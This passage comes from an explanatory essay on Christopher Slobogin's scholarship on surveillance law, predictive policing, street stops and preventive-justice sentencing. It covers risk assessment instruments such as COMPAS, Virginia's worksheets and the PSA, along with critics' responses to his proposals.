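Requiring suspicion in proportion to intrusion presupposes a suspect. When a city puts cameras on its streets or an agency collects phone records in bulk, it is not targeting anyone in particular, and most of the people it records have done nothing wrong. Slobogin calls such programmes "panvasive", meaning both pervasive and invasive. If courts required suspicion of each person, no such programme could operate. Swire admitted that he could hardly imagine a magistrate issuing a warrant before a camera could view a public street.

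*Privacy at Risk* proposed that police justify each camera system, adopt rules for using it and for storing and sharing the recordings, and answer to someone outside law enforcement. Swire, who had worked on similar privacy assessments in the Clinton administration, considered this sensible policy but doubted that an American court would soon make it a constitutional requirement.

In 2014 Slobogin proposed moving the main decision from the police to the legislature. A body that represents the people affected would have to authorise a surveillance programme in specific terms and provide for oversight, and courts could then review whether it had done so. Police would also have to apply the programme even-handedly. A city council that approved licence-plate cameras for the whole city, for example, could not let officers install them only in one poor neighbourhood. Voters are more likely to think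 carefully about a programme if they will be under surveillance themselves.

The approach leaves many decisions to the majority, which may be willing to give up more privacy than a minority would like. It also governs only the creation of these systems. If police later use the cameras to follow one person for three days, they need probable cause under the time limits.

### Virtual searches after Carpenter

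By 2010 Slobogin was using "virtual search" to mean a search that police carry out with technology and without physical intrusion. In *Is the Fourth Amendment Relevant in a Technological Age?* (2010), he imagines an officer who stops a car for a broken taillight, thinks the driver looks nervous and scans the car with an electromagnetic device from his squad car.

*Virtual Searches* (2022) updates the 2007 scheme after *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for location records held by a phone company. This limited the third-party doctrine that Slobogin had attacked. Chambers (2022), in a review of *Virtual Searches*, lists the five kinds of search into which the book divides the field:

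- **Suspect-driven:** police investigate a person they have already identified.
- **Profile-driven:** an algorithm looks for crimes or suspects that police don't yet know about.
- **Event-driven:** police start from a crime and look for people whose data connect them to it.
- **Program-driven:** the government builds cameras, databases or other systems for surveillance.
- **Volunteer-driven:** private parties search on the government's behalf.

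The older time limits mainly suit suspect-driven searches. For other searches, Slobogin relies more on legislatures and local communities, with courts providing "guardrails". He still opposes requiring probable cause for every digital search.

The Supreme Court decided a case on event-driven searches, *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026. According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 in May 2019. Police used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify the phones in a certain area at a certain time. Google's location data led them to Okello Chatrie.

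The Court ruled 6–3 that obtaining the data was a search. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that people don't share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". The Court applied this reasoning even though users had to opt in to Google's location history. *Carpenter* concerned days or months of data, but UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that *Chatrie* involved only a few hours. The justices left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable.

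Slobogin had written about the case for Bloomberg Law before the decision. The ruling closes part of the gap he identified in 2007, but the Court still has no intermediate standard for such records. His 2012 scheme would let police obtain a few hours of one suspect's records on reasonable suspicion, whereas the Court now expects a valid warrant. But a geofence also collects data about bystanders, and police often have no suspect when they request the data. His time limits don't determine how large an area or how many phones a warrant may cover, so the appeals court's pending decision matters more for his theory than the Supreme Court's ruling.

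### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses an algorithm to pick out places or people for police attention. Many scholars want to abolish it, but Slobogin would allow it under conditions. As Chambers explains, police would have to justify using the algorithm, and an officer would have to observe something that supports the prediction before searching or detaining anyone.

Under the proportionality principle, how accurate a prediction must be depends on what police do with it. They need little justification to drive past a house more often, but much more to stop the person who lives there. Suppose an algorithm lists 100 people as likely to be carrying illegal guns, and 15 of them are. That hit rate of 15 per cent is well below the 20 to 30 per cent that federal judges associate with reasonable suspicion, and further below the "more likely than not" in Slobogin's definition of probable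 cause. Even a much more accurate list would not be enough for a stop under his rules, because the officer would still have to see something suspicious.

Arrest data cause a different problem. If police patrol a Black neighbourhood heavily, they will make more arrests there for minor offences such as drug possession, even if people elsewhere break the same laws just as often. An algorithm trained on those arrests then sends more officers to the same streets. Slobogin would therefore leave minor crime out of the data. Chambers doubts that this would work, because past attempts to remove bias by excluding categories of data have failed, and says that the book doesn't examine the problem in much depth. Leaving out minor crime would probably help, because police have more choice about whom to arrest for minor offences than for murder. But it would leave less data, and figures for serious crime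 may still partly reflect where police look.

### Stops on the street

In the 2025 book *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice*, Slobogin uses the rulings on technology to challenge ordinary street stops. Under *Terry*, police can stop a person on reasonable suspicion of crime and frisk him if they reasonably suspect he is armed. As Vanderbilt Law School's *How to Fix Street Policing Using the Fourth Amendment’s Reasonableness Clause* summarises his argument, *Jones* and *Carpenter* require probable cause for covert tracking, which does not humiliate or frighten anyone as a stop can. Covert tracking is also more likely to affect white and wealthy people, while urban stops fall disproportionately on Black people. He reasons that if tracking requires probable cause, stops and frisks should too.

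This is a considerable change, because *Let's Not Bury TERRY* (Slobogin, 1998) looked to the *Terry* decision to revive the proportionality principle, and Slobogin's time limits for surveillance rely on its lower standard for stops. The surveys don't clearly support the change either, since respondents rated many kinds of surveillance as more intrusive than a frisk. But average ratings may poorly reflect the views of the people police stop most often.

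In a review of *Rehabilitating Criminal Justice*, the law professor Guha Krishnamurthi agrees that the two sets of rules should match but doubts that the change would prevent many stops. Slobogin accepts that many current stops would meet the higher standard, and Krishnamurthi would have liked an example of one that would fail it. Little will change if few stops fail the test, but if many do, police may be less able to intervene when someone dangerous has a gun.

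Slobogin identifies grounds that would no longer be enough, such as "furtive gestures" or a bulge in someone's clothing. He also cites research on New York's stop-and-frisk campaign, in which stops based on probable cause reduced weapons, property and violent crime, while the others added "nothing to the crime control effects of law enforcement". If that finding holds elsewhere, police could give up the weaker stops with little harm to public safety. But they might not do so, since an officer who now reports a furtive gesture could learn to report something that sounds more like probable cause. Slobogin accepts that police may not follow stricter rules, and devotes a separate chapter to how the law should deal with police misconduct.

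## Preventive justice and risk assessment algorithms

### From young offenders to adults

Slobogin calls his sentencing system preventive justice. The punishment an offender deserves (desert) sets the range of the sentence, and assessed risk determines the time served within it. His work relies on courts being able to use risk to release people who are not dangerous as well as to confine those who are. He first used the name this way in *Juveniles at Risk* (2011), his book with Mark Fondacaro on young offenders. The phrase is older, and Slobogin (2021) notes in *Preventive Justice* that other writers use it as a critical term for preventive detention.

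The 2021 article sets out the system for adults but takes part of its legal argument from a case about juveniles. In *Graham v. Florida* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled out life without parole for juveniles who had not killed anyone. It reasoned that nobody could know at sentencing that a teenager would never change, so the state had to offer "some realistic opportunity to obtain release". Slobogin thinks this reasoning also covers adults who have served the time they deserve, because their risk and their need for treatment can change too. The Court has not extended the reasoning to these adults, and its older decisions recognise no constitutional right to parole.

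Slobogin suggests these ranges, which a legislature could adjust:

| Crime | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Aggravated murder | 10 years | 30 years |
| Other intentional killings, rape, armed robbery | 3 years | 10 years |
| Aggravated assault | 1 year | 5 years |
| Burglary | 1 year | 3 years |
| Typical low-level drug sale | None | 1 year |

An armed robber would therefore get three to ten years. After three years, a parole board would have to release him unless a risk assessment instrument showed a high risk of violent crime. Even then, Slobogin's usual limits on preventive confinement would apply: a halfway house or an ankle monitor if that was enough, treatment if it could shorten his stay, regular review by the board, and stronger proof of risk the longer the board held him. The sentence would end after ten years, whatever his score.

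American parole boards used to have similar powers and often used them badly. Slobogin would replace political appointees with experts in risk assessment, and give prisoners lawyers and the right to challenge the evidence. Kevin Reitz, a law professor, has pointed out that much of the growth in imprisonment since the 1990s was in states that still had parole boards. Slobogin answers that those states had also made many prisoners ineligible for parole, and that states with parole boards have since reduced imprisonment faster than states without them. Both points suggest that boards follow the political mood, which is a reason to doubt that expertise alone would keep them lenient.

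### The difference from Morris

Preventive justice is a form of limiting retributivism, the criminologist Norval Morris's view that desert sets the outer limits of punishment but not the exact sentence. Morris wanted the judge to fix the exact sentence at the start. He was wary of later predictions because good behaviour in prison may not show how someone will behave outside. Slobogin instead leaves the length of the sentence, within those limits, to the parole board, which may consider only risk and treatment needs. He replies to Morris that risk assessment instruments also use information from before prison, and that conditional release lets a board see how people behave outside it.

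His ranges are also broader than those in most states that adopted versions of Morris's idea. Andrew von Hirsch and Andrew Ashworth, who think punishment should follow desert closely, would let sentences for equally serious crimes vary by only about 5 to 10 per cent. Slobogin replies that people don't agree on what a crime deserves. In a 2013 study by Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein, participants chose punishments for 12 crimes. Their answers ranged from no punishment to four years for the theft of a pie, and from one day to the death penalty for a killing by pit bulls whose owner had let them escape.

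That is good evidence against precise sentences based on desert. But it doesn't establish that risk should decide the rest, and if risk did, two equally guilty robbers could serve terms seven years apart.

### Fit and validity

The quality of the board's decision depends on the quality of its risk assessment instrument. In *Just Algorithms*, Slobogin (2021) evaluates such instruments by their fit, meaning whether they address the relevant legal question, and their validity, meaning whether they do so accurately.

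To meet the requirement of fit, an instrument has to give the probability of a specific outcome within a set period if the state does not intervene. An evaluator might report that 35 per cent of people with the same score as a prisoner committed a violent crime within three years of release, but should not say that the prisoner has a 35 per cent chance of doing so, because the figure describes the group.

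COMPAS, a commercial instrument that some American courts use at sentencing, does poorly on this test. It ranks people in tenths, so a score of one means that someone is in the lowest-scoring tenth of the comparison group, not that they have a 10 per cent chance of reoffending. It also counts any new arrest as reoffending, even for a misdemeanour, although a court may only want to know about violence.

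Some critics reject any use of group statistics to predict what one person will do. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that a particular delinquent either will reoffend or won't, regardless of what share of similar delinquents do. Slobogin replies that clinicians also compare each person with people they have met or read about, but less openly. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers clinical prediction, but a weaker one to the objection Justice Coyne of Minnesota's Supreme Court raised in a 1994 dissent, that it is wrong to confine anyone because of what other people did.

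Validity has five parts:

- Calibration: the rates that the instrument gives match how often people in each group reoffend.
- Discrimination: people at high risk generally score higher than people at low risk.
- External validity: researchers have tested it on people similar to those the court will assess.
- Reliability: different evaluators give the same person much the same score.
- Currency: researchers keep the evidence on the other four up to date.

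Slobogin would enforce these requirements through the *Daubert* standard for expert evidence. Many courts don't apply it after conviction, which he finds hard to understand when years in prison may depend on the result. But he sets no minimum figures, and admits that words like "acceptable" and "satisfactory" leave "considerable wiggle room".

### Virginia's fraud worksheet

Virginia uses a short worksheet to find people convicted of fraud, larceny or drug felonies who could safely avoid prison. In Slobogin's account, which relies on a 2018 report, the fraud version worked like this:

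| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 21 at the time of the offence | 22 |
| Male | 10 |
| Female | 1 |
| More than three earlier adult felony convictions | 10 |
| One to nine earlier adult incarcerations | 4 |
| More than ten earlier adult incarcerations | 32 |
| Under legal restraint, such as probation | 6 |

The worksheet recommended prison for scores above 30. On these figures, a man of 20 with no record has 32 points and a woman of 20 with no record has 23, so sex alone decides whether prison is recommended. Slobogin writes that the young man would also need one earlier conviction, but on Slobogin's own figures the man scores above 30 without it. The example shows how heavily the worksheet weighed age and sex, but it is not a reliable guide to the exact cut-off.

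Even if its arithmetic were clear, the worksheet would not meet the needs of preventive justice, because Virginia designed it to identify people at low risk, which in 2012 meant a 10 to 15 per cent chance of reoffending within three years. Someone just above that cutoff is not necessarily at high risk of reoffending, especially violently. The parole board Slobogin proposes would have to release such a person at the end of the minimum sentence.

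Slobogin defends counting sex as a risk factor because women reoffend less than men with otherwise similar records, so an instrument that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning about COMPAS in *State v. Loomis* (2016). In 1976, however, the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let women buy alcohol at a younger age than men, despite statistics on drunk driving. Slobogin thinks the state has a stronger interest in protecting the public and avoiding unnecessary imprisonment of women than it had in that case.

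Age raises a different difficulty, because courts usually treat youth as a reason for leniency. In a 2018 article, Slobogin and Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, found that age accounted for more than half of a COMPAS risk score. They had to reverse-engineer the score because the developer of COMPAS kept its formula secret. A judge who doesn't know how much age counts might take a 19-year-old's high score as a sign of bad character, and punish him more because of his youth, which normally reduces blame.

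Slobogin argues that a risk factor such as age is only evidence of what someone will choose to do, just as being near the scene of a crime is evidence of what someone did. He therefore doesn't conclude that risk assessment instruments should leave age out. But a trial uses such evidence to decide whether a person committed a crime, while a risk score can keep someone in prison for a crime he may never commit. The comparison therefore works only for people who already accept preventive confinement.

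### Race and arrest data

The best-known attack on risk instruments came in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on one called COMPAS. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23 per cent of white defendants. Its developer replied that Black and white people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

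Both findings can be true if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. Suppose that, in every racial group, 60 per cent of people with a high rating and 20 per cent of people with a low rating reoffend. If 500 of 1,000 people in one group have a high rating, 600 of the 1,000 do not reoffend, and 200 of those 600 (33 per cent) had a high rating. If 200 of 1,000 people in another group have a high rating, 720 do not reoffend, and 80 of those 720 (11 per cent) had a high rating.

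Slobogin wants a given score to mean the same risk for everyone. A developer who equalised error rates across groups instead would have to give different ratings to people who pose the same risk. His position depends on accurate records, however, and he accepts that arrests for minor crime can distort risk scores just as they distort predictive policing.

Slobogin offers two remedies. Developers could predict only violent crime, where he thinks arrests are less likely to depend on race. They could also calibrate an instrument separately by race. He borrows an example from Sandra Mayson, a law professor who used to practise in New Orleans, where three arrests were weak evidence that a Black defendant was high-risk but strong evidence that a white one was. A calibrated instrument would put the Black defendant in a lower risk category.

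The law professor Aziz Huq (2021), in a review of *Just Algorithms*, doubts that either remedy is enough. He argues that police also decide which violent crimes to investigate and when to give up, and that even accurate figures would partly reflect segregation and unequal access to jobs, so decisions based on them would help preserve racial inequality. Slobogin answers that if racism makes crime rates unjust, the whole criminal justice system is at fault, and risk assessment is not "the central problem". Huq thinks this misses the objection that the state chose to treat social problems as matters for criminal justice.

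Huq also expects calibration by race to face harder constitutional and political questions than Slobogin admits. Slobogin argues that it would only correct an error that biased policing caused, and so would not violate equal protection. But by his own account the Supreme Court has usually rejected racial classifications, even those meant to help a disadvantaged group. Predicting only violent crime is the safer remedy, though it doesn't solve the problem of which crimes police pursue.

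### Why he wants results to bind

Slobogin would make the results of a valid instrument presumptive, so judges and parole boards would have to follow them except in unusual cases. Departing from the results might be justified if a prisoner with a high score had since become disabled. In *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Slobogin (2023) gives another example, a defendant who has threatened to kill his wife if released.

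His main reason is that overrides tend to make predictions worse. In one study of 3,646 offenders, the results probation officers had adjusted were significantly less accurate than the original ones. Officials often count a criminal record twice by raising a score that already includes it. They also have an incentive to be cautious, because the public hears about a released prisoner who commits a murder but not about someone kept in prison who would not have reoffended.

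In a 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending correctly in 62 per cent of cases, and the instrument COMPAS did so in 65 per cent. This seemed to undermine the case for instruments, but the volunteers saw short lists of relevant facts and learned after each case whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In a later experiment, people who received no such feedback did much worse than an instrument.

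Slobogin's other reason is that judges who are free to ignore the results will keep locking up people at low risk. In the 2016 study he cites, Virginia judges overrode 40 per cent of the worksheet's recommendations. They imprisoned 42 per cent of the people recommended for alternatives and gave alternatives to 23 per cent of those recommended for prison. A rule that bound judges in both directions would have kept the first group out of prison and sent the second group there. Its net effect on the number of people imprisoned would depend on the size of each group and on where the state set the risk cutoff.

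Stevenson's 2018 study examined how giving Kentucky judges risk assessments affected their pretrial release decisions. Huq reports that Stevenson found only a "trivial increase in pretrial release", which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Slobogin also describes a sharp early rise in releases followed by a decline, but he puts the overall effect at a 4 per cent reduction in the release rate, which contradicts Huq's account.

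Slobogin blames judicial discretion, which Kentucky's Supreme Court had expressly preserved. Huq isn't sure that making the results binding would have changed the outcome. The study can't show whether it would have, because Kentucky never made them binding.

Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's sentencing instruments in a 2019 paper. Slobogin quotes their observation that judges would reduce even sex offenders' sentences when a low score gave them "a second opinion". But they also found that people with high scores received longer sentences. An instrument can therefore change who goes to prison, and for how long, without reducing total imprisonment much.

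Evidence from San Francisco is more encouraging for Slobogin. In early data on 2,298 arrests, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended detention for 17 per cent of Black people and 24 per cent of white people, while judges detained 65 per cent of Black people and 58 per cent of white people. If judges had followed the instrument, they would have detained far fewer people of both races, and a smaller share of Black people than of white people. The figures don't show how many more crimes the additional releases would have led to.

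Another problem is how high a risk must be to justify detention. Slobogin suggests that prolonged detention before trial should require about the 40 to 50 per cent certainty often associated with probable cause. In a New Mexico study he cites, only about 5 per cent of defendants with the two highest PSA scores for new crime were accused of a new violent crime, so almost nobody with those scores would meet his threshold for violence. He would also allow detention for a high risk of other crime or of missing court, which makes the threshold easier to meet but gives the state a weaker reason to lock someone up.

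### The 2025 book and current practice

Huq's remaining objection is political. He argues that police and prison unions benefit from high imprisonment, and that public resistance to masks and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic showed how little scientific evidence can do to settle a political dispute. Slobogin agrees that fear of crime hinders reform, but sees this as a reason to use risk instruments. In his view, voters will accept more releases if officials can show that the people released are low-risk. In a 2012 poll, 78 per cent of respondents said they would accept less prison time for low-risk, nonviolent offenders to close a budget deficit. He also points to New York, which restricted cash bail without adopting risk assessment and soon retreated after reports of more crime.

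*Rehabilitating Criminal Justice* (2025) makes risk assessment part of a much larger programme. Slobogin would also end convictions by guilty plea, give judges more control over questioning and expert witnesses, and create separate criminal courts. The last chapter defends "minimalism" (shrinking the criminal justice system as far as possible) against calls to abolish prisons. The chapter is his fullest answer to critics who want society to deal with crime by other means. Krishnamurthi, in his review, agrees that some prisons are inevitable but thinks that minimalism can seem "light on details". It doesn't specify, for example, when repeated traffic violations should become a crime.

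The book makes the same case for presumptive results in bail decisions. Vanderbilt Law School's *How to Reduce the Rate of Pretrial Detention Using AI* quotes Slobogin's view that this "may be the single best way" to increase releases while reducing racial disparities and protecting the public. The "AI" in the title is a fairly simple tool, the PSA, which adds up points for nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and converts the totals to scores from one to six.

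More advanced systems might predict better. Huq cites a 2017 estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that machine learning could cut one jurisdiction's jail population by 42 per cent with no increase in crime, and complains that *Just Algorithms* says little about such systems. In his 2021 article, Slobogin wrote that courts should ban any instrument whose workings people can't understand, even a more accurate one, because a defendant could not challenge the score that kept him in jail.

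The book's sentencing chapter keeps the main features of the 2021 scheme. But Vanderbilt Law School reports that the chapter now cites the sentencing ranges in the Model Penal Code, which start at one year even for the most serious felonies. In 2021 Slobogin thought that minimum was too low for aggravated murder, because the public might lose faith in the law.

He cites no state as an example of the full scheme. In 2021 he wrote that judges and officials were free to disregard risk results in every American jurisdiction that used them. The federal First Step Act of 2018 comes closer to a binding rule because it makes prisoners eligible for early release if its instrument rates them as low or minimum risk. Eligibility is still weaker than the presumption of release he wants.

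Virginia's results remain advisory. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), courts assessed 4,225 eligible people in the 2025 fiscal year, and the worksheets recommended alternatives for 49 per cent. Judges followed just under half of those recommendations, and about a third of the alternatives were jail terms of less than a year in place of prison. A judge who rejects the alternative and imposes the usual sentence still counts as following the state's guidelines. The 2016 figures may define alternatives differently, but these figures show no sign that judges have become more willing to defer to the instrument. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2025) discussed a new version of the instrument for fraud and larceny that September.

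Virginia also uses risk to lengthen sentences. For sex offenders with high scores, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 per cent, depending on the score. In 2025, judges used the extended part of the range in about 11 per cent of sexual assault cases at the two lower levels of increased risk, and in no rape cases. Slobogin's scheme would forbid these increases because it requires the maximum sentence to depend on the crime, not the offender's score.
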